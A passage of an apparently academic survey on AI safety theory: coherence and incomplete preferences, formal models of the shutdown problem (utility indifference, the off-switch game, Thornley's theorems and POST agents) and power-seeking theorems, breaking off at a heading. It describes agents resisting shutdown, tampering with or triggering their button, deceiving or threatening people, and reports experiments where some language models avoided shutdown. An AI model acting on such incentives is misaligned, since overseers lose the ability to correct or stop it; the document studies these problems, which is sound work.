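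Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose a function gives the price an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs the agent money. If the agent would pay to move from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it won't move from the third back to the first unless somebody pays it, because otherwise the round trip would be a money pump.

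Thornley accepted this as a theorem, but pointed out that it only rules out cyclic preferences. The theorem also tacitly assumes completeness, as Shah himself observed, because a function that gives a price for every pair of worlds implies that the agent can compare every pair. By the end of the exchange they agreed about the mathematics, but Shah still thought it unreasonable to expect an English summary of a theorem to list every assumption. That is fair for assumptions that nobody would question, but people do question completeness. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory.

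### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018, Shah had made a different objection, that the argument's conclusion is empty. Any agent perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the agent does what it would in fact do after a given history, and 0 otherwise. The broken thermostat maximises the number of steps on which it heats. Even the agent that paid 3 to get back to A maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to that exact series of trades. A robot that only twitches is also a perfect maximiser, though it isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense.

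So saying that an AI maximises expected utility rules out nothing until someone specifies what its utility can depend on. MacDermott and colleagues faced the same problem when they tried to measure goal-directedness, and had to choose which variables the utility function could include.

Gustafsson deals with the problem by counting two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. In his view, it isn't rational to care whether one could have kept A earlier, so the agent in the money pump can't excuse its loss by saying that it wanted A *after three trades*. But this is a rule about rationality, and an AI might care about such differences anyway.

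*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a connection, though the word "force" suggests one weaker than a guarantee. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that advanced AI will be goal-directed, but that they must rest on something other than coherence theorems.

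### Preferences with gaps

An agent can choose actions without complete preferences, although *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats completeness as necessary for choice. An agent that has to choose can pick arbitrarily, and it might do so for two different reasons.

Thornley's examples show how to tell indifference from a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first if a dollar is added to it. Now suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg might not make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

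Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The person prefers A+ to A, but has a gap between B and each of them. No utility function over these three outcomes can represent these preferences. B would need the same utility as both A+ and A, since the person has no preference between B and either of them. But then A+ and A would have equal utilities, although the person prefers A+.

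Both this claim and Shah's claim that every agent maximises some utility function are true, because Shah lets utility depend on the whole history of what the agent does, whereas Thornley considers only preferences between lotteries such as these. The conclusion that advanced AI systems will be representable as maximising expected utility therefore means something different in each case, and establishing it in Shah's sense doesn't help predict how an AI will choose between such lotteries.

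The gap also seems to allow a money pump. The person starts with A+ and is offered a swap for B, then a swap from B to A. Their preferences permit each trade, but accepting both loses them a dollar for nothing.

Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. A person who has swapped A+ for B has turned down A+. A is worse than A+, so the person refuses the second trade and keeps the album, B. This is no loss, because the person doesn't prefer A+ to B.

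Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its own preferences, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would cause trouble only if it forbade Y because X ≻ Y, while the agent preferred Y to Z. But then X ≻ Z by transitivity, so both remaining options are worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X.

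The second assumption matters in practice. If the album burns unexpectedly after the first trade, the agent would be foolish to refuse an ordinary egg just because it comes without the dollar. Thornley would blame any loss in such cases on the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. That seems right, but real AI systems seldom know every offer in advance, so they would need a more flexible version of the rule. Defenders of money pumps face a similar restriction, since they have to show that an agent loses when it knows which offers are coming.

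There is also a mathematical way to represent such an agent, which is to use several utility functions instead of one. Imagine a committee of two that makes a trade only when it has no unanimous objection. These are their invented utilities:

| | A+ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Second member | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

Both members prefer A+ to A, but they disagree about B. The committee could avoid losing the dollar by always maximising the average, in which case it would keep A+, or by leaving the disagreement unresolved and remembering what it has turned down. Only the first method makes it an expected utility maximiser, so avoiding losses doesn't show that an agent's preferences are complete.

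Some researchers even hope to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that won't resist being switched off.

### Should the past matter?

Gustafsson would reject Thornley's rule because it depends on the past. His money pumps rely on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which requires an agent to judge its options only by what it can still reach. Suppose two people each own a wedding album, and someone offers each of them an egg for it. One gave up an egg and a dollar for the album, and the other found it in the attic. They have the same preferences and options, but Thornley's rule forbids the first person to trade and allows the second to. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to treat these cases differently, and he devotes a chapter to arguing against plans that bind an agent in this way.

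*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that assuming separability amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. That isn't quite fair, since separability lets an agent remember the past as long as it doesn't count a forgone option as a reason. Thornley also has a good reply, that the rule never requires agents to do anything they would rather not do. The first person in the example doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

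The philosophical question is difficult, but its answer matters less for AI than it seems to. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI depends on predicting how systems will behave. A system that keeps a record of its choices could follow Thornley's rule whether or not philosophers thought it rational, though this doesn't show that it would. Thornley has found a flaw in the argument for completeness, but he hasn't shown that AI systems will have gaps in their preferences.

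The gap is large because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the same problem and adds that Petersen (2023) formalised the reply with a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

### What training selects for

The most promising defence of the argument appeals to how people build AI systems. Levine suggests that competition may select against agents that waste resources, until those that remain are well described as maximising something. Reinforcement learning discourages waste more directly, because an agent that goes in circles during training will usually earn less reward than one that doesn't.

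This is a better bridging premise than an appeal to theorems, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Training can only penalise losses that occur during training. Circular preferences often cause such losses, but a gap between the egg and the album causes no loss if the agent is never offered the pair of trades that would exploit it, or follows Thornley's rule when it is. Levine also warns that an agent trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal, especially in unfamiliar surroundings.

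Developers can also reward something besides outcomes. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers systems with absolute constraints, which they must not break however much good breaking them would do. If the training reward penalises breaking these constraints, abandoning them would lower the system's reward. This counts against the view, held by some people, that a capable system would abandon them because they stop it from maximising expected value.

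Perfect coherence may also not be worth achieving. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving like an expected utility maximiser has limited benefits and considerable drawbacks. Company boards are one of his examples. A board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences, just as Ana and her relatives did, yet competition hasn't made companies give up voting. Swindlers usually find it easier to lie to a company than to run a money pump on its board. Finding the action with the highest expected utility can also take an impossible amount of computation.

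However, a common training method does push towards completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people who compare an AI's answers usually have to pick one and can't call two answers incomparable. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score and predicts people's choices from the difference in scores.

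Suppose people choose A+ over A 99% of the time, but split evenly between A+ and B and between A and B. No set of scores can fit all three results. If each pair comes up equally often, the standard logistic model gives B a score halfway between the other two, and predicts that people will choose A+ over B 68% of the time. The model thus represents the gap between A+ and B as a mild preference that nobody expressed. A system trained on these scores is trained towards a complete ranking, though it may not learn to follow that ranking exactly.

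Researchers can also test whether existing models satisfy the axioms. *Utility Engineering* (2025) mainly asks language models which of two outcomes they prefer, then fits a utility function to the answers. It defines preferences as complete if, for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent. To tell a gap in preferences from indifference, researchers would also have to improve one outcome slightly and check whether the model still had no preference.

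*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes tests based on several representation theorems, including one about shopping. Suppose a model has $8 to spend. When apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, it buys four apples, although four pears would have cost only $4. When the prices are reversed, it buys four pears, although four apples would have cost only $4. If the model always prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits both choices. The paper also suggests training models to pass such tests. A model that became coherent this way would do so because its developers chose to make it coherent, and it might still be unable to avoid losses the tests didn't cover.

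## Modelling the problem of switching an AI off

The claim that advanced AI systems would resist shutdown doesn't need a coherence theorem. A system with almost any goal can do more towards it while running, so it has a reason to keep running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't assume that a machine cares about its survival, which some people say it won't unless someone programs it to. A coffee-fetching robot could be indifferent to its own existence and still have a reason to stay on until it had delivered the coffee.

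### Corrigibility

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) is motivated by a scenario in which someone has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against humanity. Armstrong points out that this only gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe the kind of system that would make the detonator unnecessary. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, which requires at least four things:

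- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

They use only informal arguments to reject two obvious ways of achieving this. Programmers could add penalties for deception, but an agent that stood to gain by misleading people would look for ways to mislead them that the penalties didn't cover. Adding such penalties would be like fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

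Programmers could also make the agent uncertain about its goal, hoping it would then welcome correction. Suppose they tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and plan to complain if it does something alarming. The agent would be uncertain only about the questions its programmers thought to leave open. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist attempts to stop it drugging them.

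### Adding a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues then study a small part of the problem formally. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, describes what the programmers want in normal operation, possibly with mistakes. Another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function that meets five requirements:

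1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will interfere with the button if this reward is too low or too high. For example, suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either reduces the value of normal operation to 9. Its expected utilities are then as follows.

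| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25, and the range shrinks as interference gets easier. The right reward also changes with the agent's circumstances. If the agent won the lottery, for example, normal operation would be worth more to it, and it would start protecting itself from shutdown. A reward that is too high may be more dangerous than one that is too low, because an agent that couldn't reach the button might do something terrible to make its programmers press it.

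Utility indifference, a technique that Armstrong introduced, adjusts the reward automatically. In Soares and colleagues' version, an agent that takes the first action a and then sees the button pressed receives U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from U_S. The agent therefore expects the same total utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent shuts down on command and won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press.

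But the same proof shows that before the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press it. This has two bad consequences. The first is that the agent violates the fourth requirement. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It won't do the little extra work needed to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. U_S may penalise machines that keep running, but f compensates the agent for the penalty.

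The other consequence is that the agent can gain by arranging for its button to be pressed when it has bad luck. Suppose U_N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press would be 10, and f would also give it 10 when the arm pressed the button. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might similarly commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

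Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might prevent the second failure. The first failure looks harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation that the agent's indifference depends on.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that wants whatever is best for a particular human but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Both get a payoff of U, which only the human knows, if the action goes ahead, and 0 if it doesn't.

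In an invented example, the robot thinks that its action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- If it acts immediately, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it waits and the human never makes mistakes, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so the robot expects 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot therefore waits, and gains 4 over its next best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write this gain as

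Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead. They prove that if the human is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Waiting gives the robot free information, since the human's decision reveals whether U is positive. If the human pressed the switch at random, like a bolt of lightning, the decision would reveal nothing and the robot would never do better by waiting.

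Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. When e = 0.4, this falls to 2, which is also the value of acting immediately.

If a robot is certain that an action is worth 10, it expects 10 from acting and 10 − 10e from waiting for a human who would wrongly switch it off with probability e. Waiting therefore never helps the robot, and it lowers the expected value whenever e is above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as a corollary and think it is sometimes the right result. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

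More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least a half, waiting is better than acting only if e is less than 1 − p. The robot therefore defers only to people it thinks are less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 99% sure, it will override anyone it expects to be wrong more than once in a hundred decisions. A robot that keeps learning about people will tend to become more confident and defer less, and nothing in the model guarantees that its confidence is justified.

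How often people make mistakes probably depends on what is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who lets the action go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is what the action is worth to the human and a larger β means more mistakes. If β = 5, this person is wrong 12% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but 45% of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) does not assume this pattern of error, or that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

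### What the game leaves out

A robot that learns from people needs a reasonable set of possibilities to start from. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes scenarios in which a programmer's mistake in specifying the possible reward functions removes the robot's incentive to obey. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the broader framework behind the off-switch game.)

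For example, suppose the programmers assume the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or +5, but forget that it could do harm. When someone tries to switch the robot off, it can only conclude that they are making a mistake. If it expects people to be wrong 10% of the time, acting is worth 7.5 and waiting only 6.75, so it bypasses them. Soares and colleagues had made much the same objection in words, with their example about drugs, before anyone had published the game. Carey then showed the failure in a formal model. Carey would prefer systems whose obedience depends on fewer assumptions, such as only that one small verified module works correctly.

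The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption. In an example similar to the paper's one about software versions, but with invented numbers, a robot can install a program on someone's computer. Only the robot knows whether the program is old or new, and only the human knows whether the computer is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

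| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | +2 | +2 |
| New program | −5 | +3 |

If the robot always waits, a human with an old computer switches it off, because letting it go ahead would give an average payoff of −1.5, while a human with a new computer lets it go ahead, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.25. But the robot can instead install the old program without asking and wait only when it has the new one. The human then knows that a waiting robot has the new program, and allows the installation only on a new computer. This raises the average to 1.75, the same as if both knew everything.

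A robot may do best to bypass a perfectly rational human who shares its goal. If the robot couldn't see which program it had, it would always wait, so giving it more information makes it defer less. If the human could see the program too, the robot would lose nothing by always waiting. In other versions of the game, more information for either side can have the opposite effect. These results came from calculating the best strategies and would have been hard to guess from the informal idea that a helpful robot should defer.

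*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), by the philosopher Sven Neth, relies more on argument and gives two reasons why a robot might not defer. First, the robot might not value learning. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and agents that follow some other rules can prefer not to learn something. Second, even a robot that values learning might not be certain to learn what people really want.

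*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a robot can learn by watching someone act. Suppose a woman either prefers coffee and will go to the kettle, or likes coffee and juice equally and is as likely to go to the fridge as to the kettle. The robot starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. If she goes to the kettle, it should be only two-thirds sure that she prefers coffee, even if she is perfectly rational.

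### Thornley's three theorems

The off-switch game assumes that designers have made a robot that wants what is best for people, while Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, allows for the possibility that they failed. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently, whatever they are. His three theorems show how hard this is, and they cover more agents than the theorems of Soares and colleagues because they don't assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

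The first theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The agent will try to prevent a press if it would rather keep running, and to cause one if it would rather shut down. Most of the assumptions are mild, such as that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a better chance of getting what it wants. The most debatable assumption is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself.

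This matters because the second theorem implies that useful agents will usually care when they are shut down, if their preferences are complete, meaning that they have no preferential gaps. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and for a given length it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2. It must then prefer a long life with 3 facts to that short life, and prefer that short life to a long one with 1 fact. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

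In the third theorem, the agent gives up facts it could have discovered in order to interfere with the button. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which doesn't take unusual patience. Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care about an extra step before shutdown in which it discovers nothing. He shows that it would then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step and discover 101 facts instead. More patient agents would give up more, though an agent without patience wouldn't be very useful.

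The natural response is to train agents to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley argues informally that nobody could be confident that this had worked. An agent punished for blocking the button might still threaten people, mislead them, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Trainers could punish each of these tricks too, but the agent might learn only a list of forbidden tricks. The third theorem makes this more worrying, since it suggests that a patient agent would sacrifice a lot to find a trick that wasn't on the list.

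### Preferences only between lives of the same length

An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions, so Thornley uses the theorems to look for solutions. He proposes giving up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the agent's whole sequence of states and actions up to its shutdown. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. A POST agent always chooses 5 facts over 4 when its life would be equally long either way, but chooses at random between a short life and a long one, however many facts each contains.

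Thornley proves that an agent satisfying POST and some further conditions maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lifespans. In an invented example, a paperclip-making agent has a 50% chance of early shutdown, and could use some of its wire to build a barricade that would reduce the chance to 10%.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Ordinary expected total |
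|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Build the barricade | 4 | 18 | 16.6 |

An ordinary maximiser builds the barricade. The POST agent does not, because it compares 5 paperclips with 4 and 20 with 18, and would make fewer paperclips with the barricade in both cases. The main attraction of the proposal is that the agent behaves this way even though its goal is terrible. Thornley hopes that POST will be much simpler to train than good values or a general aversion to resisting shutdown, and offers it as a third line of defence in case both fail. He also argues that money pumps give the agent no reason to complete its preferences, as long as it can make a plan and stick to it.

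To train such an agent, developers give it less reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. They also prevent it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before, so that it does best by choosing at random instead of alternating between short and long lives.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues used this method. Their agents moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. The researchers gave each agent two scores:

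- Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the lengths the agent chooses. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer life 80% of the time scores 0.72, and one that always makes the same choice scores 0.
- Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a life of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

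The trained agents came close to the maximum on both, which shows that the training method can produce the intended behaviour in a simple world. The result is only weak evidence about agents that can understand what their trainers are doing.

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents much less useful than the second score suggests. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in two steps, or press the button and collect 2 coins in five steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and always gets 2. A perfectly neutral agent averages 1.5 but still gets the maximum usefulness score, because it collects as many coins as it can for each length of life. If the longer life offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that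 their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

The loss may be smaller in practice than in the grid, because people who want an agent to work for longer can leave it on. The agent loses coins only when it has to act to stay on. A robot that has to return to its charger might still have this problem, if a flat battery counts as a shutdown.

POST also doesn't fully solve the building site problem, because a POST agent has no particular reason to make its machines obey the button. Defenders reply that the agent won't use resources to hide machines that disobey, so people should find it fairly easy to notice them and intervene.

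### Would an AI ignore a request to stop?

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems show that agents would resist shutdown when it matters most. The theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has made a request, and a request can change what it does. A dog that picks up something disgusting in the street would rather eat it, but may still drop it when told to. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. An agent that cares about people's wishes, even if it is imperfectly aligned, will not be indifferent between obeying the request and blocking the button.

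This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as proof that AI systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But like the off-switch game, it assumes that a request carries information, so it has some of the same weaknesses. A request won't persuade an agent that is confident the person is mistaken, or one that doesn't care what people want. Thorstad is right that someone would have to argue that future systems will be like this, but the opposite claim needs an argument too.

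Experiments with language models don't settle the question. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutting down took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

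Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. This suggests that conflicting or unclear instructions caused much of the original behaviour. However, the models were from 2025 and shutdown mattered very little in the task, so the results are weak evidence of how a more capable system would behave if it had a lot to lose.

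### What each model counts as a solution

In the off-switch game, the switch is useful because it lets a person stop a harmful action, so a robot that ignores a mistaken press has behaved correctly. Thornley requires the shutdown button to work even when the agent's goals are wrong, so it also has to work when the agent is right and the person is mistaken. A robot that ignores a mistaken press would fail this requirement.

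| | Off-switch game | Thornley's shutdown problem |
|---|---|---|
| A car ignores a toddler's attempt to switch it off | Success, if the car is driving safely | Failure |
| A robot switches itself off because its plan would probably do harm | Success, if asking people wouldn't help | Failure, if it has caused its own shutdown |
| A paperclip maker shuts down when someone presses the button | Outside the model, which assumes that the robot wants what is best for people | Success |

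In terms of Gabriel's alignment targets, Thornley wants the agent to follow one particular instruction, while the robot in the game tries to satisfy the human's preferences. A theorem about one problem may not apply to the other. For example, a proof that an uncertain robot will defer to a rational person doesn't address the worry that the robot has the wrong goal altogether.

Thorstad uses a third version of the shutdown problem, which covers only situations where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He also drops the rule against causing a shutdown, since an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it. This problem could be much easier than Thornley's, because an agent might resist shutdown in ordinary circumstances but accept it in an emergency.

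*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* puts the two main approaches in one framework by adding a shutdown instruction to a game like the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use. It requires that blocking the instruction is never the robot's best option once a person has given it. A common notation makes proposals easier to compare, but designers still have to decide whether a toddler's instruction should count.

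Anyone modelling this problem also has to decide what shutting down involves. Most models treat it as a single event, after which the agent does nothing. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is halfway through constructing a building when someone presses the button. Stopping all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building safely might require part of the agent to keep running for days.

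## What power-seeking theorems show about real AI systems

A robot that has to stay on to fetch the coffee is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that certain things will probably help an agent whatever it ultimately wants. These include staying in operation, gathering information, and acquiring money and computing power. Keeping its present goals also helps, since an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can expect fewer of them if somebody gives it a different goal. Omohundro made this argument in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, both in ordinary language. Later writers grouped most of these things together as forms of power. The theorems came afterwards, when many people already found the argument persuasive.

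### Weak and strong versions

Bostrom claimed that certain means would improve an agent's chances "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim from the inference, and adds a third claim that anyone predicting a catastrophe needs:

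1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
3. They will probably pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity will be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

The first claim is the weak version of the thesis and the third is the strong one. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Defenders of the strong version have to explain why AI systems would lack such scruples or override them.

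Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from the idea that intelligent agents that plan strategically will, by default, have incentives to gain and keep power. His argument for existential risk also rests on premises about whether people will build such agents and how hard they will be to align.

### Counting reward functions

Some AI researchers objected that the fear of power-seeking machines comes from imagining them as people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined how far the claim that machines would seek power holds without assuming human-like instincts. They took a Markov decision process, left out the rewards, and asked which actions would be best under the many reward functions one could add.

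They define the power of a state s as the average, over a range of reward functions, of the best value an agent could attain from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the discounted total reward that the best policy earns starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

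Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a room where the robot switches off for good. The right door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the robot can choose one and stay there forever. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the off room has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward, and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

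These numbers depend on the range of reward functions. If every function in it rewarded only being off, the off room would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states.

Suppose the rewards for the four rooms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the robot cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. The off room gets the 4 in six of them. In the other 18, one of the other three rooms gets it, so the right door is best.

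The proof works by swapping rewards between rooms. In each of the six assignments where the off room is best, exchanging its reward with that of any of the other three rooms makes the right door best. Every swap gives a different assignment, so the six assignments produce 18 others.

"Most" has a precise and rather weak meaning in the theorems. An action is best for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many reassignments of its rewards among states make the action strictly more likely to be best than the alternative as make it strictly less likely. An equal split is therefore enough. Thorstad's formal statement of the definition requires strictly more reassignments in the action's favor. That would make the theorem false for a reward function that rewards every state equally, because no reassignment would favor either action.

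This count also gives all 24 assignments equal weight, though they need not be equally likely. Suppose the designers want the robot to switch itself off, and nine times in ten their training gives it a goal under which the off room is best. The right door is still best in 18 of the 24 assignments, so the theorem still holds, but a prediction that the robot will take the right door would be wrong nine times in ten. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some reassignments may be more likely in practice than others.

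The theorem also covers probability distributions over reward functions, but this doesn't solve the problem, because it then counts reassignments of the whole distribution. In three-quarters of these, training would have favoured one of the other rooms nine times in ten, but this result concerns training processes that nobody used.

### What the proofs need

Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. One result holds at every discount rate but requires a strict symmetry between two actions. The possible futures after one action must include a relabelled copy of the futures after the other, and the agent must have no other way to reach either set. A second result applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise their long-run average reward.

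Pac-Man illustrates the second result. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen forever, whereas a player who survives can end up in thousands of other situations. For most ways of rewarding those situations, including many that are nothing like the game's real score, the best policy avoids being caught immediately. The result concerns only where the agent ends up.

Power can be useful for most goals even when seeking it is not the best plan for most of them. Turner and colleagues give an example in a small environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. When rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the second action is the best one two-thirds of the time. They call seeking power a detour in such cases, because a state can offer more options even when most goals can be reached faster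 another way.

Assuming that agents act optimally can also overstate their power. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a second measure of power, based on the policy an agent would come up with for each goal. By this measure, an agent that is still exploring might have more power in a place with a few obvious exits than in one with many exits it is unlikely to find.

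Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, point out that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal and that the real world is not fully observable. They show that a decision procedure only has to be "retargetable" to tend to seek power. This means, roughly, that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The robot is retargetable if changing its rewards can send it to any of the rooms. Turner also argued in 2022, as Levine did later, that an agent may not adopt its training reward as a goal.

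These corrections extend the result to many more kinds of agent, but they don't show how likely each setting is. Turner and colleagues wrote from the start that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Their suggestion that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is explicitly a conjecture.

### Adding the training process

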